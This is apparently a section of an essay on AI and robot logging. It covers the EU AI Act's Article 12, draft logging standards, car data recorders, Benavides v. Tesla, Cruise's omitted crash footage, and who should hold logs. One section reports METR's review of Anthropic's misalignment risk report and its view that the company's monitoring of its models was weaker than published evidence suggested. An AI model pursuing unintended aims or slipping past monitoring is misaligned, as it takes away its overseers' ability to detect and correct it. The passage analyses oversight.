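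### What the Act leaves open

Article 12 does not require tamper evidence. A provider could keep the log in an ordinary file that its own engineers can edit, with no hash chain or outside checkpoint. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but an operator that edits its own log is not an outsider. AESIA asks for records "without unauthorized changes", but the operator decides who is authorised, so this wording does not rule out the operator's own edits either.

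Article 21 of the Act requires a provider to give national authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request, if the logs are under the provider's control. A rejected job applicant has no equivalent right. Article 86 entitles some people to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but the explanation comes from the deployer, and the applicant cannot check it against the log.

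The fines also create an incentive to hand over a doctored log rather than none, because the fine could be lower. Under the 2024 text, a company that fails to keep logs can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while the limit for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. National laws on fraud or obstruction might add to the penalty for a doctored log.

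Two other European laws do more for individuals. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products obtain the data their use generates and pass it to someone else. This should cover a robot's sensor readings, but not necessarily information that the maker's software has inferred from them. The user might receive the distance to an obstacle but not the robot's classification of it as a curtain.

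The new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, including software. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. This gives makers a reason to have a log ready, which Article 12 alone does not provide. The directive would not have helped PocketOS, because it compensates individuals and excludes data used for work.

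### The unfinished standards

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps in Article 12. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

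Two of the unfinished standards are about logging. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes how to log an AI system's events, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 builds on it and links it to Article 12. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had gone out for consultation. A Serbian listing, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18229-1:2026* (2026), gives 27 July as the end of that consultation. The European standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and the international one on 14 June 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first logging duties apply.

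CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the May 2026 text of the European draft, defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. Although a system that matches the version on sale can still hurt someone, the definition does not mention injured people or independent auditors.

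Parts of the draft would help an accident investigator. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a log could include the alarm that Rose's care robot failed to raise. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the log until people can identify the harm and attribute it. For a biased hiring agent, that could mean keeping logs for years instead of six months. The draft also has a clause on protecting logs, and it defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a stricter standard than leaving entries unchanged.

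The international draft leaves more to the organisation. Under the November 2025 version, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the organisation "shall" identify its own requirements for protecting integrity and confidentiality. The draft lists a check for data tampering only among the steps that logging "can include". The provider must also document what the system does when something goes wrong with the log, for example when its memory fills up. An auditor could use that document to learn whether a device stops, overwrites old entries or carries on without recording.

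VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, says that a "governance scheme" determines who can read, write or delete entries. An outsider needs permission and must be able to guarantee that it will keep the data secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. Those conditions are sensible for a company receiving thousands of customers' records, but a family investigating one accident would find them hard to meet. If the operator writes the scheme, it also decides whether to give the family permission.

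### Recorders in cars

Lawmakers have had longer to work on cars, and the rules for cars are more specific about tampering and access. An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The EU has required one in every new car since July 2024. The recorder must protect the data against manipulation, the driver can't switch it off, and it must not store anything that identifies the car's owner. Authorities may use the data for accident research and analysis.

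American law doesn't require carmakers to install the recorder, but regulates it if they do. The carmaker must ensure that a tool for reading the data is commercially available, so investigators don't need the carmaker's help. The recorder has had to cover the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, adopted a rule that extends this to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second.

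The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court's authorisation to read it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and research that doesn't identify anyone. The Act covers only this recorder, not the video and driving data that a modern car sends to its maker, which are often much more revealing. The ownership rule also doesn't help a pedestrian hit by the car, who has no claim to its data.

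A crash recorder may not show whether the driver or the car was in control. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, therefore requires a separate data store. It records each time the system takes over, prompts the driver to take back control, begins an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time and a reason. The store must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, and must resist manipulation and survive a crash. UN regulators drafted a broader regulation on automated driving that keeps the idea of a dedicated data store, with a vote scheduled for June 2026.

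This store is small and reveals little about the people in the car, but it records only who was in control. If the system was driving and failed to detect a pedestrian, an investigator would need the camera and software data to find out why.

German law also specifies who can demand the data. Since 2017, a car with automated driving functions has had to store the time and place of each change of control. After an accident, the car's keeper must arrange for the data to be given to anyone who needs them for a legal claim. The data are normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car was in an accident. A similar rule for robots would have given an injured visitor a right to the relevant entries without exposing the household's whole log.

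### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

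Within about three minutes, the car had sent a "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers, with video and data from its driving systems. The car then deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs, Angulo and the Benavides family, that it did not have the data. A police investigator had taken the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. He said a technician there told him the data were corrupted.

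The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs hired a specialist who had spent years taking Tesla's computers apart. He recovered traces of the snapshot from a copy of the computer's memory, along with evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then found the snapshot on its own servers. Its lawyers said the company had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything on purpose.

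The plaintiffs' crash expert used the data to reconstruct the last seconds. He testified that Autopilot was steering, that the car had given no warning to take over immediately, and that its map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and admitted that he had not been watching the road.

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused in February 2026. Tesla had already said it would appeal. Even if an appeal removes or reduces the award, the dispute over the snapshot shows how much a claimant can depend on the maker's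 copy.

The rules on event data recorders would not have solved the plaintiffs' problem. The snapshot was not part of the event data recorder, so the law did not require Tesla to sell a tool for reading it. The car also belonged to McGee, not to the people it hit. The police had the computer but couldn't read it without Tesla.

If the car had sent a hash of the snapshot to an insurer when it uploaded the file, the plaintiffs could have shown immediately that the file had existed, but not what it contained. A better design would have kept the car's copy until a second, independent holder confirmed receiving one.

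### Who could hold the log

Each possible holder has something to hide and a different way to misuse the data.

| Holder | What it might hide | What it might misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | A defect in the product | Data from every device it has sold |
| Operator | Missing approvals or poor maintenance | Details about staff and customers |
| User | Their own misuse of the device | Recordings of family and visitors |
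| Regulator | Warnings it failed to act on | A store of private data that other agencies could search |
| Independent trustee | Mistakes by clients who pay it | Many companies' data in one place |

The maker is usually best at interpreting a log, but it has the most to lose if the log reveals a defect. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had video of the whole sequence. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. A law firm that Cruise hired found that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings with officials, and that staff who knew about the dragging had not mentioned it.

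In November 2024, Cruise admitted that it had sent NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. A hash chain would not have revealed the omission, because nobody had altered the recording. The regulators needed their own copy of the recording, or at least the right to play it themselves.

An operator can also interfere before the recorder writes anything. European lorries carry tachographs, which record driving and rest times so that police can check whether drivers take their breaks. Some drivers have placed magnets near the sensor so that the tachograph records rest while the lorry is moving. Inspectors can catch this by comparing the tachograph's record with another, such as toll data or fuel receipts.

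Giving the log to the user protects it from the maker's commercial interests, but the user may be the person at fault. McGee, for example, had good reason to want the Autopilot data but less reason to want the record of his foot on the accelerator. A user can also lose the device, or sell it with the log still on it. In a home, one adult could use the log to watch another. The user should probably be able to get a copy but not be the only one who holds the log.

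A regulator can compare many devices and spot a pattern that no single owner would see, but the public may not be able to read the data it holds. Since 2021, NHTSA has required makers to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Tesla has had its crash descriptions withheld from the published data as confidential business information. A regulator that held every household robot's log would also be a serious danger to privacy, even if the current government had no wish to look.

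An independent trustee could be an insurer, an auditor or a non-profit body. It can hold hashes, or one share of a key, without being able to read the entries, which removes most of the opportunity for misuse. As with Ghanem and Al-Bander's auditors, its independence depends on who appoints and pays it. A regulator could choose the trustee, and a levy on every device sold could fund it.

Holding a log and reading it can also be separate rights. Under American law, the National Transportation Safety Board can listen to a cockpit voice recording after an accident but may not release the audio. It publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Pilots give up some privacy to investigators in exchange for protection from everyone else. Under similar rules for a care robot's log, an investigator could hear a family's conversation but publish only the words that explain the accident.

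### Feeling trust and having grounds for it

Winfield and Jirotka think robots need a recorder to win public trust, but people can trust a robot without good reason. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 26 volunteers followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and then an alarm sounded and smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot again instead of leaving the way they came in, although half had just seen it navigate badly.

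A small calculation shows when a log provides grounds for trust. Suppose half of all operators are careful and half are careless. An independent reader finds no violations in the logs of 90% of the careful operators and 30% of the careless ones. If an operator's log comes back clean, the chance that the operator is careful is:

0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

Now suppose that operators hold their own logs and the careless ones remove awkward entries, so that 90% of their logs also look clean:

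0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

In the second case, the customer has learned nothing from the clean log, because the chance was 50% to begin with. A customer who doesn't know who holds the log might feel equally reassured in both cases.

### Experiments on recorders and explanations

No published experiment seems to compare people's trust in the same robot or vehicle with and without a recorder. RoboTIPS staged accidents to test whether investigators could find the cause, rather than to measure trust. The closest evidence comes from experiments on explanations, which a device could generate from its log.

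Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) put 64 people in a driving simulator with a car that sometimes braked by itself. Drivers preferred being told why the car was braking, such as for an obstacle ahead. Being told only what the car was doing led to worse driving. Drivers who got both messages drove most safely but found the combination unpleasant.

Trust may also depend on when an explanation is given. Na Du and colleagues (2019) tested 32 people in a simulated automated car and found higher trust when the explanation came before the car acted than when it came afterwards. Logs are most useful for explaining events afterwards, so this result suggests they may not do much to put passengers at ease. The study offers little evidence about people who learn of an accident from the news, who may care more about the quality of the investigation.

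Mark Edmonds and colleagues (2019) showed 150 people a robot opening medicine bottles. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary of what it had done. Most people would get a summary from an investigation, since few would read the log itself.

Too much detail can reduce trust. René Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course whose classmates had graded their essays. When students got a lower grade than they expected, explaining how the software had adjusted it restored their trust, but also showing them the raw grades and the size of the adjustment removed the benefit. This was one small study of grading, so it doesn't establish how much of a log a robot maker should show, but it is a reason to test a few versions before assuming that the fullest one is best.

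These samples are too small to measure modest effects. With two equal groups of n people, an experiment has a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference in average trust only if the difference is at least about:

d = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ n)

The effect size d is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the normal spread of people's answers. With 30 people in each group, as in the robot experiment, the smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect is about 0.72, which is large. To detect a small effect of 0.2, they would need about 390 people in each group. Peter Hancock and colleagues' 2011 review of experiments on trust in robots found an average effect of 0.71 for the factors studied, and a robot's performance was among the strongest factors. If a recorder's effect is much smaller than 0.71, experiments with 30 people in each group would probably miss it.

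Larger experiments have also found a harmful effect. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people in total used a computer model to estimate the prices of flats. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information overloaded them. Displaying a robot's log could have the same effect on a carer who is supposed to notice when the robot goes wrong.

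A better experiment would vary both the recorder and the robot's reliability. Some people would use a reliable robot and others an unreliable one, and half of each group would be told that an independent body reads the robot's log. If knowing this raised trust by ten points for both robots, it would not have helped people tell the reliable robot from the unreliable one. If trust rose by ten points for the reliable robot and fell by ten for the unreliable one, the recorder would have given people better grounds for trust, even though average trust stayed the same.

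### When an outsider sees what the public does not

An AI company's risk report largely summarizes records that outsiders can't read. In 2026, Anthropic reported that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR examined this claim in October 2026 in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

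METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also had access to examples left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

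A reader of the public version could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the overall risk for the wrong reason. The reason matters for the next model, because if the risk is low only due to limited ability, there is less reason for reassurance as models improve, whereas strong monitoring might have continued to work.

Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, which could have helped someone evade its monitoring. But whatever the reason, readers can't tell whether the missing examples are better or worse than the published ones, so a company can leave a misleading impression while publishing only true statements. Unlike the report on the Hugging Face attack, METR's review said in which direction the withheld material had moved METR's judgement. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR had less reason than Anthropic to make the monitoring look good.

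### Reassurance and surveillance

People who expect logs to build trust often assume that devices and their operators will behave better when recorded. Peter Wouters and John Bos (2000) found encouraging evidence of this among human drivers. They studied 840 vehicles in company fleets, 270 of them with data recorders, and estimated that the recorders had reduced accidents by about 20%. If recorders had the same effect on robots' operators, people would have reason to trust the robots more.

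Evidence from police body cameras is less encouraging. A trial by David Yokum and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, to wear cameras or not, and found no significant difference in the use of force or in complaints from the public. Its random assignment and larger sample make it stronger evidence than the fleet study, though officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them. Neither study involved AI. Fear of dismissal wouldn't change a model's behavior, so any improvement would have to come from the companies that make and run it.

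The worry about false reassurance seems well founded, because a company could meet Article 12 with a log that its own staff can edit. Customers who read that the system "keeps automatic records under EU law" would probably assume more protection than they have. If the final standards require outside checkpoints for dangerous systems, the legal presumption of compliance would give customers some grounds for confidence. But if the standards leave the log's integrity to the company, the presumption could cover a log that is no use in a dispute with that company.

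Even an accurate log can harm people by subjecting them to surveillance. One of AESIA's worked examples is a system that recognises employees' faces to record attendance. To be treated fairly, employees need a log detailed enough to reveal whether the system often fails to recognise those with dark skin. But that log would also show when each employee arrived, left and took breaks, which their manager could use to discipline them.

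The employer could let an outside auditor read the individual entries and give managers only the error rates. It could also log each time someone opens the record. An employee could then find out when her manager had looked up her arrivals, much as J.M. could with his bank in *Pankki S*. The access log needs a second writer too, because an audit is unlikely to catch a manager who can read the attendance record without leaving an entry.
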